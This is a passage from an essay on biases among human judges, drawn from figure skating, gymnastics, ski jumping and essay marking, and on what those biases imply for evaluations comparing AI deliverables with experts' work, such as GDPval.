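*p* = (observed win rate + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1)

With *a* at 0.82, the division makes any uncertainty in the observed win rate about one and a half times as large.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a more general formula that also works when judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Fiedler wrote it for LLM judges, but the algebra is the same for people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses error rates of 30% and 10% as an example.

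Suppose judges wrongly pick the AI's memo in 30% of the cases where the human expert's is better, and wrongly pick the expert's in 10% of the cases where the AI's is better. An AI that writes the better memo half the time would then win 60% of comparisons. This lead comes entirely from the difference between the two error rates, since equal error rates can only shrink a lead.

The 82% figure also depends on weak assumptions. GDPval's judges could call ties, so 71% is not the agreement rate for a two-way choice. Judges are also more accurate when the gap in quality is wide. If the AI's work were always far better, nearly every judge would see it, and its win rate could approach 100%. That is one reason GPT-5.5's 84.9% can exceed the supposed limit of 82%, and another is that it includes ties.

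The most worrying assumption is that judges make mistakes independently. The agreement formula can't reveal a mistake that most judges share. It gives 71% agreement whether judges are right 82% of the time or 18% of the time.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a small example of experienced judges doing no better than chance. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a page on its visitors, predicted the results of 50 real tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. The paper's explanation is that they shared a theory of what makes a page succeed. That may be true, but the majority vote doesn't prove it, because the majority vote of 15 people guessing independently would also be right about half the time.

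### The size of a win and the cost of a failure

In a win rate, a memo that is slightly easier to read than its rival counts the same as one that saves the client from a lawsuit. Testers can record some of this difference by asking judges how strongly they prefer the winner. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) did this when comparing AI systems with one another, and calculated a second, "strict" win rate that counted only strong preferences.

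Losses vary even more. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3% "catastrophic". That category covered harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

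GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these catastrophic losses make up less than 2% of its deliverables, or roughly one in 55. That doesn't show GPT-5 was more dangerous than the experts, because professionals sometimes make terrible mistakes too, and the researchers didn't report the same ratings for human deliverables that lost. Newer models may do better.

A few large losses can outweigh a very high win rate. Suppose that in 98 cases out of 100, the AI's memo is worth $500 more to the client than the lawyer's. In each of the other two, the AI misses a precedent, which costs the client $50,000. The AI has a win rate of 98%, but the clients are $51,000 worse off in total than they would have been with the lawyer's memos.

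The usual safeguard against AI mistakes is to have a person check the work. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess one deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional who tried GPT-5 once, checked the result and redid the task if necessary would work only 1.12 times as fast as one without AI. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

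## Do judges favour certain performers, and does hiding identity prevent it?

Judges can pick the wrong memo by accident, as in the cases so far, but they can also favour a particular performer. The best records of this come from international sport, where the panel often includes a judge from an athlete's own country.

Suppose an Italian judge gives an Italian skater 8.6, while the rest of the panel averages 8.2 for the same programme. They all watched the same skating, so the gap of 0.4 can't come from its quality. It could come from generosity, since some judges mark everybody high. If this judge also gives foreign skaters 0.3 more than her colleagues do, only 0.1 is left as favouritism:

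favouritism = average gap for compatriots − average gap for everyone else

*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 works. Half of the 34 studies that looked for favouritism towards compatriots did not correct for some judges being more generous than others. The more careful studies still find favouritism in figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics. Where effect sizes are comparable, the favouritism equals between 13% and 50% of the standard deviation of the marks that a panel gives to a single performance.

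### Skating judges and ski jumping judges

Figure skating was near the top of that range. The economist Eric Zitzewitz studied skating and ski jumping in a 2006 paper and returned to the skating results in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012). Judges placed skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did. A bias that large shows up reliably in as few as 20 to 25 performances.

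The foreign judges on the panel were also more generous to a skater when one of her compatriots sat beside them. Each foreign judge's bonus was about a third of the compatriot's. Suppose the compatriot on a panel of nine adds 0.3 points and the other eight add 0.1 each. Together they add 1.1 points, and 0.8 of that, or 73%, comes from the foreigners. (Zitzewitz's own estimate is 70% to 75%.)

This also makes a simple comparison of marks misleading. Comparing the compatriot's mark with the others would show a gap of 0.2 and suggest that she had raised the panel's average by about 0.02, when the average actually rose by 0.12.

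Zitzewitz's explanation is vote trading, in which judges swap favours across performances or events. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dance. She later retracted the statement. A more innocent explanation is that judges dislike disagreeing with the rest of the panel. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, found that skating judges adjust their marks to agree with the panel, so they might raise a skater's marks because they expect the judge from her country to do so.

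But conformity can't easily explain why, in later data from 2003 to 2009, skaters also gained 0.094 points from having a compatriot on the panel of a *different* event at the same competition. The gain from a compatriot on their own panel was 0.390 points. A judge in the pairs event has no marks to follow from an Italian colleague who is judging ice dance. I find vote trading plausible on this indirect evidence, but Braeunig considers the practice largely unproven.

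Ski jumping judges favour their compatriots too, but the other judges seem to offset this. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, reports that the other four judges lower their marks very slightly, leaving the jumper no better or worse off. He attributes the contrast with skating partly to who picks the judges. The international ski federation chose the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, whereas national skating federations chose their own and tended to send the most biased. Ambitious judges therefore had a reason to be fair in minor ski jumping contests and biased in minor skating ones.

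The evidence that judges push back against a colleague's favouritism is weaker than the evidence for the favouritism. According to Braeunig, one later study found ski jumping judges reinforcing a colleague's bias when there were no spectators, and another found that much of the apparent pushback disappears after allowing for home advantage. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* describes an analysis of 76,775 marks from 2010 to 2017 in which the favouritism persisted. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 style points more than their colleagues did, compared with a standard deviation of only 0.3 for marks on a single jump. Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no favouritism.

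### Gymnastics, and the gap between bias and cheating

A tenth of a point matters more between two Olympic finalists than between two mediocre gymnasts, and judges also make smaller errors when marking the best. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, therefore scale errors as they did in their study of eight sports, and add a term for national bias:

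mark = panel's median + (judge's generosity + national bias) × usual error + chance

In men's artistic gymnastics, the national bias was 0.43 times the usual judging error for all gymnasts and 0.68 times for the top eight in finals. The usual error at a mark of 9.0 is 0.15, so a finalist with a compatriot judge could gain about a tenth of a point (0.68 × 0.15). For women, the figures were 0.28 and 0.55. Acrobatic gymnastics and trampoline showed no national bias, and judges did not mark down their compatriots' closest rivals in any discipline.

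In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had an average bias of 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges. A few judges had a bias two or three times the usual error. Removing the marks from compatriot judges would have changed the final ranking in 42% of the all-around finals, but the medals in only one.

None of this shows how many judges cheat on purpose. Favouritism that increases in finals looks deliberate, but Braeunig lists studies of other sports that found no such increase. Judges and athletes from the same country learn the same ideas about what good skating or gymnastics looks like, so an honest judge may prefer the style she grew up with. People also tend to like what they have seen before, which can have a similar effect.

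This distinction matters for blinding, which means hiding from judges who or what produced the work. Hiding a skater's nationality stops a judge from favouring Italians because they are Italian, but a judge who prefers the Italian style will still favour skaters who use it.

### What happened when skating hid its judges

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union hid the judges' identities instead, by no longer publishing which judge had given which mark. As with a secret ballot, this was meant to discourage deals, because a judge could agree to one and then break it without being found out. The union also began dropping some judges' marks at random. At the 2006 world championships, this draw decided which pair won silver and which won bronze.

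Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking for favouritism in the usual way, because they couldn't tell which mark came from the skater's compatriot. Zitzewitz instead compared the same skater's results with and without a compatriot on the panel, adjusting for how strict the judging was in each round and whether the skater was competing at home.

There is no sign that making marks anonymous reduced favouritism, as it was supposed to. The advantage of having a compatriot judge was about 20% larger after the change, even though the average panel had grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted the influence of any one judge. The increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that anonymity made favouritism worse.

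The scoring system changed soon afterwards to one with fixed base values for jumps and spins. Under it, having a compatriot judge added about 0.6 points to an average score of 59. The advantage appeared in the marks that depend on judges' opinions but not in the base values or the deductions for falls, which suggests that skaters weren't simply performing better when a compatriot was judging.

Zitzewitz's method shows that an Italian skater scores higher with an Italian on the panel, but not which score is fair. The Italian judge might be cancelling out a prejudice against Italians among the other judges.

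The union went back to naming the judge behind each mark before the 2016–17 season, according to *home country preference analysis* (2018), the published code and data behind a BuzzFeed News investigation. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* found that judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points more, across more than 1,600 performances. Tim Gerber, a former US skater, told the reporters that a federation can replace a judge whose marks it doesn't like. The union later suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics. Both were among 16 judges the reporters had found to consistently favour their own country, according to *Figure skating authorities suspend two Chinese judges*.

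Naming judges makes favouritism easier to catch, but it is less clear whether it makes them fairer. Braeunig cites a ski jumping study in which public marks seemed to reduce bias and a skating study in which they did not, though the skating study did not account for generous judges. Changing how marks count may reduce favouritism more than naming judges does. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, found that favouritism in freestyle skiing became mostly insignificant once organisers dropped the highest and lowest marks.

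### The 2026 ice dance dispute

A French judge's ice dance marks were disputed at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates to the gold by just over a point, according to Michigan Public's *USA's Madison Chock and Evan Bates win ice dance silver* (2026). In the free dance, the French judge had put the French couple ahead by nearly eight points. Without her marks, the Americans would have won, according to Newsday (2026).

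The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chock and Bates say their near perfect skate felt like a win* (2026) reports that five of the nine judges preferred the Americans in the free dance. Almost 17,000 people had signed a petition for an investigation when Reuters published *ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026). The skating union replied that judges' scores normally vary and that it had full confidence in these scores.

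The French judge's marks decided the result, but that doesn't prove favouritism. In a contest this close, removing one judge can easily change the winner, and three other judges also put the French couple first. A proper test would use the calculation from the start of this section to compare her marks for French couples with her colleagues' marks over many competitions, then subtract her usual generosity. Eight points for one couple on one night is a good reason to run that test, which nobody outside the union could have done under the old anonymous system.

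### Famous skaters and unknown ones

Judges can favour performers for their reputation as well as their nationality. In *A Reputation Bias in Figure Skating Judging*, Findlay and Ste-Marie (2004) asked judges to mark the short programmes of 14 female skaters, only some of whom they knew. Skaters received higher placings and higher technical merit marks from judges who knew them, but their artistic marks did not differ significantly.

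Reputation did not matter more for artistry, even though artistry is harder to define. The judges' notes showed that knowing the skater made no significant difference to which elements they identified or what deductions they made. They apparently saw the same jumps and mistakes but gave the known skater more credit. With only 14 skaters, the study is too small to settle how large the effect is in real competitions.

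According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, Robert Salomon and David Waguespack found that countries that persistently dominate a sport benefit from the subjectivity in its judging. Sprinters from a famous team don't get this advantage because they are ranked by time.

### The same text with a different label

AI also has a reputation, and researchers can test its effect more cleanly than in skating because they can show two groups of readers the same text and change only the author's name.

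In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) tested whether readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem affect their ratings. They used poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model. They told one group of readers that the poems were by people, told another that they were by AI, and told a third nothing about authorship. Readers rated a poem lower on most qualities when they believed AI wrote it, regardless of who actually had. The readers who were told nothing preferred the AI's poems.

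In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much authorship labels sway judges. They took passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in dozens of ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. The judges, 556 people and 13 AI models, saw the passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels shifted choices towards the passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models.

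A judge who knows that a piece of creative writing came from an AI will probably score it too harshly. This may not hold for other kinds of work. People may value a poem partly because it expresses something its writer felt, which few people expect of a spreadsheet. A judge who thinks computers are good at arithmetic might even check an AI's figures less carefully than a colleague's.

### When style gives the source away

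Blinding should remove the label effect if judges can't tell who wrote what. In another of Porter and Machery's experiments, 1,634 ordinary readers guessed whether poems were by a person or by AI, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Experienced users of AI are much better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, gave 300 non-fiction articles to five people who often used these tools for writing. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. People who rarely used the tools did little better than chance. Newer models may be harder to spot, but more professionals now use AI at work and have had time to learn to recognise its writing.

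The GDPval files did not include model names, but Patwardhan and colleagues list some clues to their source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced also contained a more visible clue, stray black squares. A judge who had seen a few of these could probably recognise the next one, but she should also mark it down because the squares are a flaw in the work. When the researchers told the model to check its formatting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Most of that gain presumably came from better work, but some could have come from judges finding the AI harder to recognise. The experiment can't separate the two.

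The fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which expert readers favoured the AI's writing only after fine-tuning, has the same ambiguity. Fine-tuning also cut the share of passages that AI-detection software flagged from 97% to 3%. Before fine-tuning, the experts may have disliked the AI's clichés themselves, or they may have recognised from the clichés that a machine wrote the passages and marked them down for that reason.

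A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI would win 50% of comparisons if the judges had no idea where the work came from. They recognise its work 60% of the time, and recognition makes them 14 percentage points less likely to choose it. Then

change in win rate = 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 percentage points

and the AI wins only 41.6%. If recognition helps the AI instead, it wins 58.4%. The 14 points are borrowed from a literary experiment, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for GDPval.

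After judges score each piece, testers can ask them to guess its source. A correct guess doesn't necessarily mean that the judge recognised the AI's writing, however. A judge who thinks AI writes badly will guess that AI wrote the worse of two memos, and she will be right if it did.

Rewriting everything in one neutral style would hide the source better but also change the work, so Patwardhan and colleagues left style and content alone. If a lawyer's memo is better partly because it is clearer, for example, a rewrite could remove that advantage.

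Even imperfect blinding is worth having, since a judge who is unsure of the source has less basis for favouritism. The skating union instead hid the judges' identities from the public in 2002, which made favouritism harder to detect. An AI test can hide the performers from the judges and still let the public check for favouritism, for example by publishing each judge's choices under a code number.

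### Who picks and pays the judges?

The company that builds an AI system often also runs the test that compares it with people and pays the judges, as OpenAI did with GDPval. A judge who wants more work from the company might want to please it, much as a skating judge might want to please her federation.

The comparison with skating is imperfect because a GDPval judge has to work out which file came from an OpenAI model, while a skating judge knows which skater her federation wants to win. A GDPval judge may also have a reason to favour the human, for example if she is an accountant who thinks that AI threatens her job.

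In the first GDPval results, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came top, and did especially well on appearance according to Patwardhan and colleagues. This is some evidence that the judges did not favour models from OpenAI, the sponsor. It doesn't show whether they favoured AI in general, because that bias would have helped Claude too.

Having a central body choose the judges might help, as it seems to have done in ski jumping, but it does not guarantee better judging. The international gymnastics federation hand-picked "reference judges" and gave their marks extra weight. Heiniger and Mercier report that these judges were no more accurate than the ordinary ones, and sometimes less accurate.

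Testing directly whether conflicts of interest affect judges would require a second panel of experts from the same occupations, hired by an independent body and given the same unlabelled files. If the developer's judges preferred the AI's work 60% of the time and the independent judges 50%, and the panels were otherwise alike, who hired the judges could well explain the gap. GDPval had no such second panel, so we can't tell from its results whether it mattered who paid the judges.

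## How do order, expectations and other judges' marks shift a score?

A judge with no favourites may still give the same performance 8.0 one time and 8.3 another. The mark can depend on how early the performance came, how good the previous one was, what the judge expected to see and the marks the other judges gave. Much of this is anchoring, the pull of an earlier number, performance or expectation on a later judgment.

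Heiniger and Mercier consider such biases fairly small in international gymnastics, partly because averaging several marks reduces them, and think judges' skill matters much more. But averaging only helps with errors that differ from judge to judge, and everyone on a gymnastics panel watches the gymnasts in the same order. People testing AI can reduce order effects by giving each judge the same files in a different order.

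### Going early or late

Later performers often score higher. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that marks rose with position in the running order at the Eurovision Song Contest and at the World and European figure skating championships. Judges' better memory of the last acts can't fully explain this, because Eurovision marks showed a similar rise whether judges scored each song straight after hearing it or waited until the end.

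Bruine de Bruin suggests in BioEd Online's *Compete last finish first* that judges compare each performer with the earlier ones and look for what is new: "You ask yourself, did the last one have this neat new thing?" When everyone is good, most of the new things they notice will count in the performer's favour.

A random draw gives everyone the same chance of a good slot, but whoever draws a bad slot is still at a disadvantage. In skating, the draw set the order only for the first round. Skaters with better marks then went later in the second, so those who drew a late slot got higher marks in both rounds.

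Late performers may also score higher because they are better, if coaches save their best athletes for last. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) avoids this problem by using only finals in which a draw decides the order, with 1,434 routines from 2009 to 2017. Each later place added 0.044 standard deviations to women's execution marks, while the effect for men, 0.006, was indistinguishable from zero.

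A woman who performed last of eight instead of first would therefore score about 0.3 standard deviations higher (7 × 0.044), or between roughly 0.07 and 0.2 points depending on the apparatus. In the 2012 Olympic beam final, Catalina Ponor of Romania, who performed second, tied for third place with Aly Raisman of the United States, who performed last. Raisman took the bronze because she had the higher execution mark. On the study's average, performing six places later adds almost 0.2 points on the beam, but nobody can tell whether the order decided that medal.

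Joustra and colleagues offer two explanations for why only women showed the effect. One is that women's execution marks include artistry, which leaves more room for opinion. The other is that women may perform better when they know the score they have to beat, in which case the later routines are better and the judges are right to score them higher. But the true effect could be the same for both sexes, because the gap between the estimates for women and men is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

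Not all studies find that going later helps. Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, found that the advantage of going later disappeared across 1,239 routines from the 2013 world championships after he allowed for their difficulty. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that expert judges tasting blind on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish.

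Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges avoid extreme marks early on. A professor who gives the first student an A has no higher grade left for a better student, and one who fails the first student has to fail everyone who does equally badly. If so, going first would lower a good performer's score and raise a poor performer's.

In one experiment, judges rated a gymnastics routine as bad, average or good. Of the judges who expected to rate only that routine, 57% called it bad or good, compared with 25% of those who expected to rate eight. Both groups saw the same routine first, so the difference must come from how many routines they expected to rate. In two further experiments with filmed oral exams, good students got an A 11.5% of the time when judges saw them fifth, and never when judges saw them first. Poor students got an F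 30.6% of the time when seen fifth and 22.4% when seen first.

If a judge scores AI and human memos out of 100 and avoids extreme scores at first, the scores of the early good and bad memos will be closer together than they should be. Shuffling the memos shares the cautious marks fairly between AI and humans, but it doesn't correct the scores. Judges could instead mark everything at the end, and Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary evidence that this works. However, the early Eurovision judges marked at the end and still favoured later acts.

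Marks can also drift over much longer periods. People who rated short stories in random order over two weeks gave higher and higher marks, and the marks on a television dance contest rose across 20 seasons. Judging seems to feel easier with practice, which makes judges more generous.

Changes in how generously judges score can bias any AI test that reuses old human scores. Suppose a panel scores the lawyers' memos in January and a new model's memos in June. If the judges have become three points more generous by then, the model's scores will be three points too high relative to the lawyers'. The testers could detect this by mixing some of the January memos in with the June ones. Pairwise comparison mostly avoids the problem because the judge sees both memos on the same day.

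### What a lucky slot did for pianists

Finalists who play later in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium tend to rank higher, even though a draw decides the order, so it has nothing to do with talent. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) used this pattern, with data from eleven competitions, to separate two explanations for why pianists who do well there tend to succeed afterwards. The jury may pick the best pianists, or a high rank may attract concert promoters.

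The simplest version of the calculation compares pianists who drew late slots with those who drew early ones:

effect of one rank = difference in later success / difference in average rank

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the late group finishes two ranks higher on average and later plays ten more concerts a year. Because the groups are equally talented, each rank is worth five concerts. *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), an earlier version of the study, concludes that high scores affect later success. The method assumes that the slot affects a career only through the rank, which would be false if more promoters came on the last evening, for example.

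If a high rank itself brings success, a winner's later career is weaker evidence that the jury was right. Likewise, a model that wins a widely reported judged comparison may attract customers because of the publicity, and its sales would then be poor evidence that the judges chose well.

### The performance before

A mark may also depend on the performance immediately before it. A gymnast who follows a high scorer gets a higher mark if the judge's marks move towards the previous one (assimilation), or a lower mark if they move away from it (contrast).

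Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, meaning that a gymnast's score tended to move toward the previous gymnast's. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, give the correlation between consecutive gymnasts' scores as 0.31 after allowing for the running order. In experiments, Damisch and colleagues also varied how similar two athletes seemed, for example by changing their apparent nationalities. Judges' marks showed assimilation when the athletes seemed alike and the opposite effect, contrast, when they seemed different.

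The Olympic result has not held up well. The order in 2004 wasn't random, and if weaker gymnasts go first and stronger ones last, gymnasts who compete one after another will get similar marks even from perfect judges. Allowing for the running order may not remove all of that similarity. *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2015) found no effect of the previous gymnast. Joustra and colleagues also found none in finals where the order was randomised. Their estimate was −0.013 with a standard error of 0.028, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one near 0.31.

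Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found contrast instead. Each round had eight pairs of divers, and the correlation between a judge's successive marks within a round was negative in six of the eight events he studied, with an average of about −0.21 across all eight.

But some of that would appear even with perfect judges. The pair after the best of eight has to be worse and the pair after the worst has to be better, so a random order of eight produces an average correlation of about −0.13. The divers also kept the same order in every round, so a draw that happened to alternate strong and weak pairs would be counted five or six times. The evidence for contrast is therefore much weaker than it looks.

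The best evidence of a link between successive marks comes from exam essays, which are closer to legal memos than somersaults are. Zhao and colleagues analysed 146,727 marks that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. Each rater received essays at random. An essay tended to get a higher mark if the rater had given more of the previous nine essays at least 16 out of 20. When four of those nine had scored that high instead of one, the next mark was about 0.6 points higher, or 13% of a standard deviation. The effect varied widely between raters and was smaller among the more experienced ones.

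The earlier essays may not be the cause, because a rater who feels generous for an hour will also give high marks one after another, and the data would look much the same. Either way, a student's mark depends partly on when the rater reads the essay. Zhao and colleagues also mention a study of medical licensing exams that found a contrast effect, so it would be unwise to assume a direction.

None of these studies involved AI. People who rate hundreds of chatbot answers in a day work much like the exam raters and may well have the same problem. Earlier research on essays found less assimilation when more time passed between marks, so the problem is probably smaller for GDPval's experts, who spent over an hour on each comparison.

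### Which piece of work comes first

In a pairwise comparison, the judge usually reads one piece of work before the other. Suppose an AI's memo deserves 70 points and a lawyer's deserves 60. The table shows what happens to the AI's lead under different kinds of order effect when half the judges read the AI's memo first and half read the lawyer's first.

| | AI's memo first (AI, lawyer) | Lawyer's memo first (AI, lawyer) | Average AI lead |
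|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 70, 60 | 70, 60 | 10 |
| Second memo gets 3 extra points | 70, 63 | 73, 60 | 10 |
| Assimilation: second mark moves 2 points towards the first | 70, 62 | 68, 60 | 8 |
| Contrast: second mark moves 2 points away from the first | 70, 58 | 72, 60 | 12 |

Varying the order so that each side's memo comes second equally often cancels the advantage of coming second. But assimilation still narrows the gap between the two scores, and contrast still widens it, whichever memo comes first.

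The bonus doesn't cancel so neatly in a win rate. Let *p* be the probability that a judge prefers the AI's memo when order plays no part. In a share *c* of comparisons, the judge can't decide and picks whichever memo came second. If each memo comes second half the time, then

observed win rate = *c*/2 + (1 − *c*) × *p*

With *p* at 70% and *c* at 20%, the AI wins 76% of comparisons when its memo comes second and 56% when it comes first, for an average of 66%. Randomising the order keeps the bias from favouring either side, but the result is still closer to 50% than it should be. A tester who always showed the AI's memo second would report 76%.

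In this simple model, the gap between 76% and 56% equals *c*, so testers who record the order can calculate the original 70%. The figures are invented, and we can't infer from skating results how large *c* is for professionals comparing long documents. It may be small when judges can move back and forth between two files, which a skating judge can't do with two skaters.

### What a judge expects to see

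In team gymnastics, coaches usually put their weakest gymnast first and their best last, and the judges know it. To test whether this affects marks, Plessner (1999), in *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, had 48 judges score a filmed men's team competition in which the same routines appeared either first or fifth in the team's order. Routines scored higher when they appeared fifth, although this depended on how difficult the judging was.

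The judges' expectations partly changed what they saw. They recorded individual elements of the same routine differently, whereas the skating judges who favoured skaters they knew had recorded much the same elements as their colleagues.

A good routine could also score lower when it goes first because judges avoid extreme marks at the start. If so, a bad routine should gain from going first, whereas it should lose marks if judges expect little from the first gymnast. The weak students in the oral exams did gain from going first, but those judges had no reason to expect the weakest student first, so both explanations may be right in gymnastics.

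An AI evaluation can create expectations by showing judges a suggested score, perhaps from an LLM judge, before they give their own. One way to write the resulting pull is

final mark = own mark + *w* × (suggested mark − own mark)

where *w* is the weight the judge gives to the suggestion. Suppose a judge would give the AI's memo 70 and the lawyer's 60. The LLM judge suggests 80 for the AI's memo and 60 for the lawyer's. If *w* is 0.3, the AI's memo gets 73 and its lead grows from 10 points to 13. Random order doesn't help at all, because the suggestion stays with the memo wherever it appears.

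Seeing an LLM judge's suggested score first would bring human judges' marks closer to it, which could make the LLM judge look more accurate than it is. Agreement between the two is useful evidence of the LLM judge's accuracy only if the people gave their marks before seeing its score.

A reference answer can cause a similar problem. Judges who first read a lawyer's memo as the model solution may mark down an AI's memo that reaches the right conclusion by another route. But a reference answer also helps judges catch mistakes. Plessner's experiment makes these risks plausible, but we can't tell from it how large they are for written work.

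### Seeing other judges' marks

In some judged sports, judges see their colleagues' marks after each performance, before scoring the next. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) calls this open feedback. A later gymnastics experiment tested its effect on 23 certified Flemish judges, randomly divided into panels of up to five. Some panels scored 15 filmed vaults with open feedback and others scored them without it, and then all the panels scored another 15.

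Marks varied less within panels whose judges saw one another's marks, and this continued in the second half, after the researchers had stopped showing judges the other marks. Judges who merely feared standing out could then have gone back to their own opinions. The researchers concluded that the judges had been unsure of the right mark and had used their colleagues' marks as information.

According to *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* (McGee, 2025), diving's world federation warns judges that after giving a mark out of line with the rest of the panel, they may adjust their next mark to make up for it. The next diver then gains or loses points because of someone else's dive.

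Judges who see each other's marks can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. Suppose five judges would give a memo 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0. They compare marks, and each moves halfway towards the average of 8.0. The new marks are 7.5, 7.75, 8.0, 8.25 and 8.5, so the spread has halved but the average is still 8.0. If the memo deserved 7.0, the average is still one point too high, but the panel looks more certain. If the judges instead move halfway towards the most senior member, who gave 9.0, the average rises to 8.5, which is 1.5 points too high.

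The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation if judges discuss the work before scoring it. The formula that links agreement to accuracy assumes that judges make mistakes independently, so it doesn't apply after they have talked to each other. If discussion raised agreement among GDPval's judges from 71% to 90%, using the formula anyway would raise the estimate of each judge's accuracy from 82% to about 95%.

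Discussion can also make judges more accurate. If one senior lawyer knows that a higher court has overturned the precedent in memo A, the others should hear about it before they choose. Testers can keep that benefit by having every judge write down a mark before the discussion and another after it, and explain any change. The explanations help testers distinguish changes based on new information about the memo, such as the overturned precedent, from changes made because two colleagues disagreed, which may reflect only that the judge was outnumbered.

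## Do judges reward good work or the appearance of good work?

Even impartial judges who see the work in random order and mark it alone can give credit for the wrong thing. A legal memo with neat headings and thirty citations looks like the work of a careful lawyer, but those features are a good clue to its quality only as long as it takes a careful lawyer to produce them.

### Harder routines, higher execution marks

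Gymnastics allows a test of this because two separate panels have judged each elite routine since 2006. One panel calculates a difficulty score with no upper limit, mostly from set values for each element. The other starts at 10 and deducts points for execution errors. A harder routine shouldn't earn a higher execution score and, if anything, should earn a lower one because errors are more likely, as Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff point out in *Cultural Bias* (2016).

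Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines at the 2009 world championships got higher execution marks, even after the researchers allowed for other known biases, such as those linked to the running order. They called this difficulty bias.

Rotthoff repeated the test on the 2013 championships in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*. He measured both scores in standard deviations from the average, and compared each gymnast's results on different apparatus, so the finding can't simply come from better gymnasts attempting harder routines. For women, the result was roughly

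execution = 0.195 × *d* − 0.147 × *d*² + other factors

where *d* is the difficulty of the routine. On this curve, a routine of average difficulty gets an execution mark 0.34 standard deviations higher than a routine one standard deviation easier, which is worth about a quarter to a third of a point. Adding another standard deviation of difficulty brings only 0.05 more. For men, difficulty made no measurable difference.

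The women's result could have several causes other than biased judging. A gymnast whose best apparatus is the beam will probably attempt a harder routine there and also perform it better. Joustra and colleagues note that some gymnasts in qualifying rounds, which these studies seem to have used, give up on one apparatus to concentrate on another. That could lower both scores on the apparatus they give up on. The difficulty panel also scores the routine as the gymnast performs it, so a badly botched element can lower her scores from both panels.

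However, men also specialise and make mistakes, and their marks showed no such link. The difference may lie in the judging, since only women's execution marks include artistry. But according to Joustra and colleagues, judges on the beam and floor can also deduct points from women for "insufficient complexity or creativity of movements". A judge who gives a more complex routine a higher execution mark may just be following the rules.

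Morgan and Rotthoff acknowledge that the cause is hard to isolate, and Rotthoff writes that the ideal test would assign difficulty at random. The link between women's difficulty and execution scores is well supported, but without such a test, the claim that judges are at fault is much less certain.

Difficulty might also affect scores by giving judges more discretion. Callahan and colleagues found that harder routines raised execution marks more when the judge's country had a trade agreement with the gymnast's, which they treat as a rough sign of shared culture. They suggest that hard routines contain elements that judges have rarely seen and have no settled standard for.

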